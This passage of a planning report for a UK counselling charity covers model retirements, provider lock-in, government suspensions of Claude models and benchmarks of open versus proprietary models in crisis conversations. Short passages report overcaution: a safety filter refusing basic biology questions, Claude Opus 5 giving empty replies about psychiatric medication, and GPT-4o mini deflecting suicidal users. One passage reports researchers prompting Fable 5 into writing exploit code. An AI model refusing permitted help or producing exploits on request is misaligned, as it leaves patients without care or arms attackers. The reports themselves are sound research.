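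The policy would allow a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI has not publicly invoked them. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on a small trade site, notes that the entry gives no reason. A customer complained on OpenAI's forum on 30 October that the shutdown came "without required notice", and by mid-November nobody had replied. According to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published on 4 December, the January date had not changed. A service should treat six months' notice as OpenAI's usual practice and have a plan it can carry out in three months.

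OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in place of all four models. It costs less per token than any of them, but it reasons before it answers unless the customer changes the setting. The reasoning can slow the reply, and it can add to the bill because OpenAI charges for the hidden reasoning as output. It also counts towards the maximum reply length, so a limit that suited GPT-4o could leave a patient with an incomplete reply or none.

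Services that fine-tuned GPT-4o lose more, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the underlying model and is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It first set 6 January 2027 as the last day for existing customers to start new jobs, then moved the date forward to 15 December. On Azure, a fine-tuned GPT-4o can run until October 2027, a year longer than the ordinary version.

### When the successor is not available in the region

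A service that must keep inference in one country may have no replacement model to test. Microsoft releases new models first on Global deployments, then on Data Zone deployments, and last on regional ones, so its retirement schedule can list a replacement that regional customers can't yet use.

GPT-5.1 was the named replacement for GPT-4o, but it had no regional deployments before the upgrade. Microsoft created them by upgrading the GPT-4o deployments in eight regions, seven in the United States and one in Sweden. In a notice that a customer reproduced in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, Microsoft said it would set GPT-5.1 as the replacement on 9 March 2026, 22 days before the retirement date, and upgrade deployments in the weeks between. Customers could try GPT-5.1 earlier on a Global deployment. They could safely test it there with invented conversations,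 but a service that had to keep its data in one country could not have used real transcripts.

Customers outside those eight regions had less information. In April, Fernando (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *Azure OpenAI Australia East Standard*, what would replace the GPT-4o that his organisation ran in production in Australia, whether the successor would be at least as capable, and whether he could keep a regional deployment.

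A volunteer moderator replied that Azure showed a retirement date of 3 June for that deployment, and that Microsoft had not confirmed a successor. He suggested opening a support ticket and, if the organisation's compliance rules allowed it, using a Global deployment as a stopgap. A moderator working for Microsoft wrote that retirements always come with a designated replacement and "do not introduce capability regressions", but she named no model. However, in June Microsoft's own schedule listed no replacement for GPT-4.1, which was due to retire in October, and the oncology results give reason to doubt that replacements avoid capability regressions.

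In *Clarification needed*, Ammann (2026) asked nearly the same question in May about Switzerland North, where he could find no equivalent regional model. The charity could face this problem too if it used a regional deployment in London to satisfy an NHS commissioner. It should ask Microsoft about this in writing as soon as it chooses a model, and agree with the commissioner what happens if the answer comes late. The fallback could be temporary processing in the EU or a temporary return to human-only chat.

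### When the chat is a medical device

If a claim to treat depression made the chat a medical device, the charity could count as its manufacturer. Changing the model might then need approval from a regulator as well as from the clinicians.

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the manufacturer instead describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes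 must stay within the device's intended use.

This arrangement suits a company that retrains its own model on new data. The charity would be planning for a successor that may not exist yet, on a timetable set by the provider. The charity could define the change as a move to another model that passes a stated set of tests, with stated limits on dangerous replies. The FDA would have to believe that the tests could catch a change like the one from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1, and it is uncertain whether the agency would accept such a plan for a counselling chatbot.

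In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published five non-binding principles for these plans. Under British device law, makers of the lowest-risk devices certify their own products and judge changes themselves. Makers of higher-risk devices must report substantial changes to the independent body that certified the product. Suppliers to the NHS in England must also follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0129, which requires them to update their risk records when they modify a product, even if it is not a medical device.

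In the EU, the body that certified a device must approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. The Medical Device Regulation also lists new or modified algorithms among the software changes that can require a new product identifier. The EU's AI Act is closer to the American approach. It requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but does not count changes that the provider planned in the first assessment as substantial. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

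All three systems rely on the manufacturer knowing which software is in its product. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, requires a list of third-party components with their versions. A manufacturer cannot keep that list accurate if its product calls a moving alias, a model name that the provider can switch to a newer version.

Approval can also take longer than the notice a provider gives before retiring a model. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers, but a device built on a Claude model could lose that model 60 days after notice.

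### Starting before the notice arrives

Even without a regulator, 60 days is tight. The charity might need four weeks to adapt its instructions, about as long as the Melbourne researcher's first chatbot took. If clinicians then needed two weeks to test the replies, and correcting faults and testing again took two more, only four days would be left for illness, holidays or a successor model that fails.

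The charity should therefore plan from the earliest possible retirement date. Anthropic guarantees Claude Haiku 4.5 only until 15 October 2026, so it could give notice any day now. The guarantee for Claude Opus 4.6 ends on 5 February 2027, so Anthropic could give notice from 7 December 2026.

Several checks reveal an approaching date:

- OpenAI's list of models, which software can query, includes a shutdown date for models that have one.
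- Azure offers a similar query, but its labels are confusing. "Deprecating" there means that the model still works, and "Deprecated" means that it has gone.
- Anthropic's console exports usage by model and access key, which exposes forgotten uses of an old version.
- Chatbot builders and website plugins often keep the model's name in a settings database, where a search of the code will miss it.

Providers also send emails about retirements, but Anthropic warns customers on cloud platforms not to rely on them. Microsoft writes to the owners of the Azure subscription, who may be IT contractors rather than the people who run the chat service.

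The provider's recommended replacement is a starting point, but it can change or soon be retired itself. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, which was due to shut down on 11 December, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. In June Microsoft suggested replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini, which was due to retire just 13 days after GPT-4o mini. A charity should check a successor's retirement date before testing it, to avoid a second migration soon after the first.

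When the successor has passed its tests, the charity should move new conversations to it and let those in progress finish on the old model. Otherwise the new model has to continue from the old model's replies, perhaps while someone is disclosing abuse. The charity should make the switch several weeks before the retirement date, because it can return to the old model only while the provider still runs it.

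## What ties a service to one provider and how access can be lost

When a provider retires a model, the charity has a deadline for moving its chat to another model. The more of the provider's own tools the charity has built into the chat, the more work the move takes. Access can also end within hours, and then patients get only what the charity has already prepared.

### Instructions, stored conversations and search indexes

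The charity's 1,500 tokens of instructions are ordinary text that it could paste into another company's model in a minute. But any new model, whether from the same company or a rival, needs about eight weeks of adjustment and clinical checks.

Some services have also stored data with the provider. OpenAI's Assistants API kept a customer's instructions, choice of model, reference documents and user conversations on OpenAI's servers. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025) gave customers a year's notice that the API would close on 26 August 2026. Microsoft retired its own version the same day, according to Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026), so customers who had bought the feature through Azure lost access too.

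OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* recommended turning each assistant into a reusable prompt. On 3 June 2026, the company announced that reusable prompts would end too, on 30 November. A team that followed the advice early had to move its instructions twice in 15 months, the second time into its own code. A developer who replied to OpenAI's forum announcement could find no way to export an assistant and suggested copying the text by hand.

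Threads were harder to save because OpenAI declined to provide an automated tool for moving them, and customers have not been able to retrieve them since the closure. If a counselling service had kept its only record in threads, a patient who came back in September would have found a chat with no trace of the abuse she had disclosed in July. OpenAI's replacement, the Conversations API, also keeps the history on OpenAI's servers, so a service that adopts it without saving its own copy takes the same risk.

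Search indexes can also tie a service to one provider. Retrieval-augmented generation usually finds the right guidance by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so if the charity changes its embedding model, or the provider retires it, the charity has to run every passage through the new one. For a few hundred pages of contraceptive guidance that is quick and cheap, provided the charity still has the original text. Checking that searches still find the right passage takes longer, because a similarity score that indicated a relevant passage under the old model may not do so under the new one. The charity could avoid this dependence by running a small open embedding model on its own server.

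### The WhatsApp assistant in Pakistan

*Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a menstrual-health assistant for young women in Lahore that relied on both the Assistants API and GPT-4o. The researchers designed it in workshops with 30 college students, then tried it for two weeks with 13 women, who exchanged 403 messages with it. They chose WhatsApp because Pakistani phone companies sell cheap data packages that cover it but not general browsing, and GPT-4o because it wrote better Urdu, including Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters), than the alternatives.

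The trial ended before OpenAI's closures, so no participant lost access. To run the assistant again, the team would have to rebuild part of it.

| Part | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp connection, server and language classifier | The team's own, but the server needs new code to call a different API |
| A gynaecologist's questions and answers | The team's own text, which needs a new search index |
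| Instructions for the assistant | Text the team can reuse and adjust for a new model |
| Conversation threads | No longer retrievable from OpenAI, though the researchers had the chat logs for their analysis |
| GPT-4o | Due to shut down on 14 January 2027 |

Reprogramming the service for a new model would be less work than checking the new model's replies. During the trial, two of the researchers and a doctor monitored the conversations and saw no harmful or inaccurate replies. They would have to repeat this monitoring with a new model in English, Roman Urdu and a mixture of Urdu and English, because participants used all three.

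If GPT-4o were replaced, the team would also have to watch for changes in behaviour it had never specified. It had not given the assistant a gender, but Urdu verbs mark gender, and GPT-4o used feminine forms for itself. One participant had been reluctant to ask personal questions until she noticed this. A successor that used masculine verbs could put her off even if it passed every test of medical accuracy. The team can now ask for feminine verbs in its instructions, but it only found out that gender mattered by interviewing the women afterwards.

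### Fine-tuned models, certification and the terms on outputs

A customer that fine-tunes a proprietary model never receives the resulting weights, so it cannot keep the model running after the provider shuts it down. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI lists 6 January 2027 as the closing date for everyone else, and a service planning a last fine-tuning job should confirm that date with OpenAI.

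A health service can keep its training examples and use them to train another model, but it would have to pay again for the training and for clinicians to check the result. A service that deleted its copy after uploading it should download the examples from the provider while it still can.

If the chat service counts as a medical device, the manufacturer's safety evidence covers the replies of one model. To switch models, the manufacturer must repeat the clinical evaluation and, for a higher-risk device, wait for approval of the change. The risk analysis, quality system and test conversations carry over.

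Contracts restrict another way of leaving a provider. The charity might want to train an open model on the hosted model's best replies, since its clinicians have already approved them. In June 2025, OpenAI's services agreement barred customers from using "Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A January 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibits using the company's services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

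It is unclear whether a charity's private counselling model competes with either company, because the charity would not sell it but would use it instead of buying from the provider. OpenAI's clause allows a "Permitted Exception". The equivalent exception in its *Business terms* (2023) covered models meant mainly to classify or organise data, which would have included a classifier that spots crisis messages. The charity should check the definition in its own contract and, if it wants to train a model that writes replies, ask for written permission. Replies that its own counsellors wrote are not the provider's output, so the clause does not restrict them.

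Anthropic has enforced its clause at least once. *Anthropic bans OpenAI from using Claude for training* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 because OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety work. A counselling charity is much less likely to lose access this way than a direct rival.

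### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related, more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer that day. Its other models remained available.

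The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This account comes from the company whose product the government had stopped, but Anthropic named the models, so others could repeat the test.

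On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer.

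The model returned with a new filter, which Anthropic trained to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also block harmless requests more often. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter was aimed at computer security, but *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the returned model also refused basic questions in biology. A service that had tested the model on 10 June therefore had reason to retest it in July before resuming its use with patients.

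No health service appears to have reported losing a patient chat. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too little time for clinicians to approve it. The services at risk were those whose software moves to the newest model automatically, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig singled out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The firm also described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model on national security grounds.

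If the charity had been running on Fable 5 with no alternative, it would have lost 19 days of service, or about 12,700 conversations at its volume, including some 250 crisis conversations. The outage would have started late on a Friday night, when its programmers were probably at home. As a British organisation, the charity would also have been among the customers the order was aimed at. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American services might have kept their access while the charity stayed cut off.

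### When health agencies had to stop using Claude

Three months earlier, US health agencies had lost access to Claude because of a different dispute. The Defense Department wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out.

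HHS, the US health department, cut off staff access to Claude on Monday 2 March instead of taking six months. It told staff that day that they could no longer log in, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. A spokesperson confirmed the ban to the trade site Fierce Biotech and said that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available (*HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*). The State and Treasury departments also switched away from Claude that day, according to Satter and Rozen of Reuters.

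An employee of the FDA, which is part of HHS, told NOTUS that colleagues had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts for Claude, and that the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts". The FDA's own assistant, Elsa, which helps staff review drug applications, began moving to Gemini. Elsa had run on Claude inside a government-approved Amazon cloud (Chew and Yang, 2026, *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*). Buying through a cloud company gave the FDA no more protection than a direct account would have, because the order applied to the customer.

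The ban lasted about a month. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the president's order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). GSA, the government's purchasing agency, then restored Anthropic's products, and HHS staff got Claude back with their old conversations (TechRadar, *'Orwellian Notion'*). The judge ruled against the government again in August (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models*, 2026). That ruling alone did not lift the Pentagon's ban, because Anthropic also had to win a parallel case in an appeals court in Washington.

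The people affected were office and scientific staff, and none of these accounts mentions a patient losing care. The charity could face something similar if an NHS commissioner or a large funder told it to stop using a supplier. It should check whether its grant agreements allow this and how many days it would have to comply.

### Suspended accounts, outages and prices

Providers can also cut off a single customer. Anthropic's terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, allow it to suspend a customer for breaking its usage rules, if the law prohibits the service, if a supplier that Anthropic depends on cuts Anthropic off, or if serving the customer would result in "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, reports that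 a suspension can affect a whole organisation and that Anthropic does not clearly promise a warning first. The post is weak evidence of how often this happens.

OpenAI's June 2025 agreement forbids customers to "allow minors to use OpenAI Services without consent from their parent or guardian". UK law exempts counselling services from the need for parental consent, and a 15-year-old who asks about contraception may be relying on that exemption. The charity could therefore comply with the law and still break its contract. It should tell OpenAI that some patients are under 18 when it applies for zero retention, but it also needs written agreement that this clause does not apply to the chat.

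Outages are shorter but more frequent. If the provider were down for 0.5% of the month, or under four hours, the charity would lose about 100 conversations, including two crisis conversations. Two providers may also fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours.

Providers seldom raise the price of a model already on sale, and increases usually come with its replacement. Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. In November 2024 Anthropic launched its successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at $1 and $5, though it cut the price slightly a month later. At the launch price, the charity's monthly bill would have risen from about $240 to $960. The charity could have covered the increase, but a service with fifty times the traffic might have had to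 look for another model just as it lost the old one.

### Which defences work against which failures

The events above stopped different things, and a backup that would have solved one would have been useless in another.

| Event | Would another model from the same provider help? | Would a second provider help? |
|---|---|---|
| Order against one model (June 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension of the charity's account | No | Yes |
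| Ban on a supplier by a government or funder | No | Yes, if the ban does not cover it |
| Outage at the provider | Sometimes | Usually, unless both rely on the same infrastructure |
| Closure of a feature that stores data | No | Only if the charity has its own copy |

The cheapest protection is a second model version from the same provider that clinicians have already approved. It needs no new contract, and it would have been enough in June 2026. The version the charity used before its last upgrade is a natural choice until the provider retires it.

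A second provider covers more cases but takes much more work. The charity would spend about eight weeks adjusting and checking the second model, and would repeat some of that whenever either company retired a version. Before any emergency, the charity would also need a processor contract, an approved retention setting, an entry in the impact assessment and a line in the privacy notice. If it waited until the first provider had failed, it could be sending accounts of abuse to a company its patients had not been told about. The second provider should use a different cloud company from the first.

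A routing layer makes switching quick. This software runs on the charity's server, holds the instructions for each model, sends each request to the provider in use, and switches to the other after an error or a timeout. Commercial routing services do the same, but they handle every message and so become another data processor. A router can send patients to a model nobody has checked, so the charity's should contain only approved models. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to review data restrictions and validation procedures before they reroute work, and to record which substitute they used. Someone should also send test messages through the router to the backup provider every week to catch an expired key or a spending limit.

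The charity can store its own conversations at almost no cost, since a month's worth is about 62 million tokens of text, or perhaps 250 megabytes. Its server already resends the history with every message, so the charity can switch a conversation to another model halfway through. Privacy limits how long it can keep conversations, so it needs to set a deletion period and enforce it. It can keep its instructions, guidance documents and test conversations indefinitely if it wrote them itself, because they then contain no real patients' data.

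### Switching rights in the EU Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of cloud services the right to leave their provider. They need to give at most two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, but can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the customer's data available for at least 30 days after that and then erase it. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

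The Act protects customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The British charity would therefore not have these rights unless its provider put them in every customer's contract, though an Irish counterpart would. The Act's definition of a data processing service probably covers hosted models. A customer can take away its inputs and outputs, among other things, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property, so a fine-tuned model's weights would probably stay with the provider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the rules for custom-made services and small providers, so an auditor should check which text is in force.

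The Act would have helped little in the cases above. It governs how a customer leaves a provider, and does not require the provider to keep a model running or to override a government's order. It is most useful earlier, when a service is negotiating a contract and can ask for a list of what it will be able to export and in what format.

### The message patients see when everything fails

If no approved model is available, the patient still has to see a message, which clinicians should write in advance. The charity should store it both on its server and in the chat page, so that it appears even if the server is down. It should appear after an error, an empty reply, a reply that stops halfway, or a wait of perhaps 20 seconds.

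For a British service, the message would give 999 for immediate danger, Samaritans on 116 123 at any hour, and NHS 111, which has a mental health option. It should also include a text service, such as Shout on 85258, for people who chose text chat because they could not speak aloud. Under-19s can call Childline on 0800 1111. Numbers change, so someone should test each one every few months.

If the chat fails, the message should list crisis numbers and also tell anyone who may need emergency contraception to go to a pharmacy or sexual health clinic that day. Emergency contraceptive pills work only within three to five days, depending on the type, and work better the sooner a patient takes them. The patient who missed two pills and had sex at the weekend may run out of time if the chat fails on a Tuesday and the message only invites her to try again later.

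The charity should also send crisis conversations to a person. It has about 13 a day, which a small rota could handle, but it could not staff all 670 conversations. It needs a classifier on its own server to identify the crisis conversations, because if it used OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a suspended OpenAI account would stop both the chat and the crisis check. A classifier misses some people, so the message should give every patient a way to ask for a human and the hours when one is available.

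## How open models score in counselling and crisis conversations

An open model would free the charity from a provider's schedule for retiring models, but switching only makes sense if patients get help that is at least as good. In tests from the second half of 2026, the best open models matched the best proprietary ones or scored about two points lower out of 100. Smaller open models, which an organisation of the charity's size might run itself, are further behind at asking a patient in crisis the right questions. None of the tests tracked what happened to real patients.

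Five studies have each given open and proprietary models the same test. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), people with psychiatric training rated single replies to counselling messages. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) measured how often models replied harmfully to messages like those of people in crisis. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) marked answers to mental health questions against doctors' criteria. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) simulated whole therapy conversations, and *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) did the same for crises.

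| Study | Measure | Best proprietary model | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badawi and colleagues | Quality, 1 to 5 | GPT-4o, 4.70 | Llama 3.1 8B, 4.48 | 0.22 |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez | Share of harmful replies | GPT-5 nano, 0.26% | DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.51% | 0.25 points |
| Pombal and colleagues | Quality, 1 to 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.83 | GLM-4.6, 3.76 | 0.07 |
| Flathers and colleagues | Quality, 0 to 1 | GPT-5.5, 0.624 | Kimi K2.6, 0.627 | None |
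| Vowels and colleagues | Handling of risk, 0 to 100 | Claude Fable 5, 96.11 | Kimi K2.5, 94.00 | 2.11 |

The rows use different scales, so the gaps in them are not comparable. Only some versions of Mistral Large and of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are open. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) lists Qwen 3.5 397B as open-weight and Qwen 3.6 Plus as closed. Moonshot, also Chinese, has published the weights of its main Kimi models, but the charity should check the weights and licence of the exact version it wants.

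### Ratings of single replies

Badawi and colleagues sent 500 messages from three public counselling datasets to nine models and collected one reply per message from each model, 4,500 in all. Two co-authors scored every reply on guidance, informativeness, safety, interpretation, empathy and helpfulness, without knowing which model had produced it.

The proprietary models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini (4.57) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (4.56) took the first three places. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, came fourth, well ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (4.12). The other open models scored between 3.60 and 4.23.

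The average scores don't show how often the smallest models failed. The raters gave a guidance score of 3 or less to 8% of GPT-4o's replies, 25% of Llama's and 78% of Qwen3 4B's. For safety, 0.4% of GPT-4o's replies and 0.8% of Llama's scored 3 or less, compared with 8% and 10% for two Qwen models.

All five open models had between 4 and 8 billion weights, and GPT-4o is almost certainly many times larger, so the gap of 0.22 reflects size as well as openness. The researchers capped replies at 512 tokens, which may have cut off replies from models that write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI is also about to remove the two top-scoring models from its API.

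Flathers and colleagues compared newer and much larger open models. Three clinicians picked out the 610 mental health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Twenty models replied to each one, and separate runs of GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the replies. A score of 0.627 means that replies earned, on average, about 63% of the available points.

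Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, but it was statistically tied with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The open models DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.554) and V4 Flash (0.538) scored slightly above Claude Sonnet 5 (0.533). Even the small Qwen3-8B (0.446) scored about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.441). Two proprietary models sometimes refused to answer and returned an empty reply, Claude Opus 5 in 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly on psychiatric medication, and Claude Fable 5 in three.

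This is good evidence about ordinary questions on anxiety, low mood or postnatal depression, but weak evidence about crises, because only 19 of the 610 conversations concerned suicide or self-harm. The conversations are also public, so developers could have trained their models on them.

Another weakness is that most of the newer results depend on marking by language models, which researchers checked against clinicians to varying degrees. In *CounselBench* (2026), Li, Yao and colleagues asked 100 mental health professionals to assess answers to questions from a public counselling forum. The answers came from GPT-4, Gemini, the open Llama 3 and human therapists. The professionals often rated the models' answers above the therapists', but they frequently flagged the models for giving medical advice that a counsellor should not give. Language models given the same task scored the answers higher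 than the professionals had and missed safety problems.

### Explicit and veiled suicide risk

Arnaiz-Rodriguez took 2,044 messages from 12 public datasets that mix counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. About 40% of the messages showed some kind of crisis. Five models answered each message three times, with no instructions about their role, and GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

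Self-harm produced the worst results. From the published percentages, this was the number of harmful replies each model gave out of 417:

| Model | Weights | Harmful replies to messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Proprietary | 73 |

GPT-5 nano, a small proprietary model, did better than any of these overall, and no more than 1.2% of its replies were harmful in any category. But the two open models ranked between two proprietary ones, so openness alone explains little. The study attributes the differences mainly to how developers train models for safety. The total of 417 is close to the charity's 400 crisis conversations a month, so the counts roughly indicate a month's harm if each conversation contained one such message and the charity gave the model no instructions. The charity's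 instructions and filters should reduce the numbers by an unknown amount.

GPT-4o mini rarely replied harmfully but had the lowest average score, 4.55, because it often apologised, said it could not provide the help needed and suggested a professional instead. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages got a middling score. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 4.92, close to GPT-5 nano's 4.94, but its replies were long, factual and emotionally flat.

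GPT-4o mini was one of the models tested and also judged the replies. It does not seem to have favoured itself, since it ranked its own replies last on average. Its scores were within one point of a human rater's 84% of the time, while the two human raters were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Agreement within one point is loose on a five-point scale, and small differences between models could disappear with another judge.

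All five models did worse when the risk was not stated openly, as when someone asked for information about a dangerous act without saying why. A model might answer such a message as an ordinary factual question. The study gives no separate figures for these messages, so the gap between open and proprietary models on them is unknown. They would be harder to spot in the charity's chat, because patients have good reasons to ask about pills and doses. A model that sees the earlier turns has a better chance of spotting them than the tested models, which saw only one message.

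Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models on that kind of gradual disclosure, in 125 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting. GPT-4o played 200 simulated patients, 160 of whom were dealing with suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, drug or alcohol misuse, or several of these. The patients revealed the risk little by little in conversations of up to 20 turns.

The risk score combines clinical judgement, which includes recognising that there is a risk, with risk exploration. Exploring risk means asking about things like how immediate the danger is, what has happened before, what protects the person and whether they have sought help. Nearly every model scored close to 100 on judgement (mean 99.8), but exploration scores ranged from 22 to 93 (mean 79.9). The combined score is roughly the average of the two, so it shows differences in exploration at about half their size.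 The last column below estimates each model's exploration score by assuming a judgement score of 100.

| Model | Weights | Risk score, best setting | Estimated exploration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Proprietary | 96.11 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 96.02 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Proprietary | 94.05 | 88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 94.00 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 93.41 | 87 |
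| Qwen3-32B | Open | 90.80 | 82 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 90.72 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Proprietary | 90.11 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 89.45 | 79 |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 85.27 | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open | 84.46 | 69 |

The gap between the best open and the best proprietary model is about four points on exploration, and for Qwen3-32B it is about ten. A patient who writes that some nights she wishes she were dead would probably get a kind reply from any of these models, but the weaker ones are more likely to leave out a question that a counsellor would ask, such as whether she has thought about how she would do it. The benchmark classes passive thoughts like hers as low severity, and only 15 of its 160 at-risk patients were in that group, compared with 89 in imminent danger.

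The researchers also tested each model with two sets of instructions, a bare "helpful assistant" line and one describing a warm, user-led conversation. The second set raised the risk score in 24 matched pairs and lowered it in 37. With it, IBM's small open Granite 4.0 H Micro gained 18 points, while one version of Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Super lost 6. The charity has adjusted its 1,500 tokens of instructions to one proprietary model, so testing an open model with them unchanged could understate or overstate what that model can do.

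GPT-4o also scored the conversations. It matched the clinicians' consensus rating on 94.2% of items, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. This comparison favours GPT-4o, because a consensus rating varies less than one person's. Agreement was lower on the severity of suicide risk, where clinicians agreed with each other 65.7% of the time and GPT-4o matched their consensus 77.5% of the time.

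The researchers checked that the simulated patients wrote like real ones only in conversations without risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk. Nobody has compared the simulated crises with real ones. The test was in English. Some conversations reached the limit before the model got to safety planning, and the scoring then left safety planning out.

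The benchmark is also practical for a health service because its public leaderboard adds new models as they appear. The researchers keep the test conversations secret so that developers can't train on them, which is another advantage. But with GPT-4o's shutdown, the researchers may soon need another way to run their judge, or a new judge whose scores might not match the old one's. Kivira Health, a British company, paid for the platform, and its chief technology officer co-led the work.

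### Longer conversations

Pombal and colleagues, most of whom work at the digital health company Sword Health, tested how models behave as therapists. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 50 patients, each with a detailed life story and about half with severe depression or anxiety. Twelve models each held a 20-turn conversation with every patient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each whole conversation on clinical competence, ethics, response to the patient, the therapeutic relationship, and faults typical of AI, such as wordiness.

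GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.68) and GPT-5 (3.60). The differences were statistically significant. The other open models ranged from 3.48 for Qwen3-235B Instruct to 2.16 for Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 2.86, below Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B (3.05).

Every model did worse on every criterion when the researchers lengthened the conversation from 20 turns to 40. They counted each message as a turn, so the conversations grew from 10 exchanges to 20. The charity's conversations average 12 exchanges, slightly more than the researchers' standard length, and its longest ones probably fall in the range where quality drops. Scores also fell by up to 5% with severely ill patients.

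Four psychologists read a sample of the conversations and rated them independently of the judge. In 67% of comparisons, the judge agreed with the psychologists' average view of which of two models had treated the same patient better, where guessing would give 50%. The psychologists agreed with one another 53% to 76% of the time. Gemini's 0.07 lead over GLM is therefore a weak reason to prefer it for patients.

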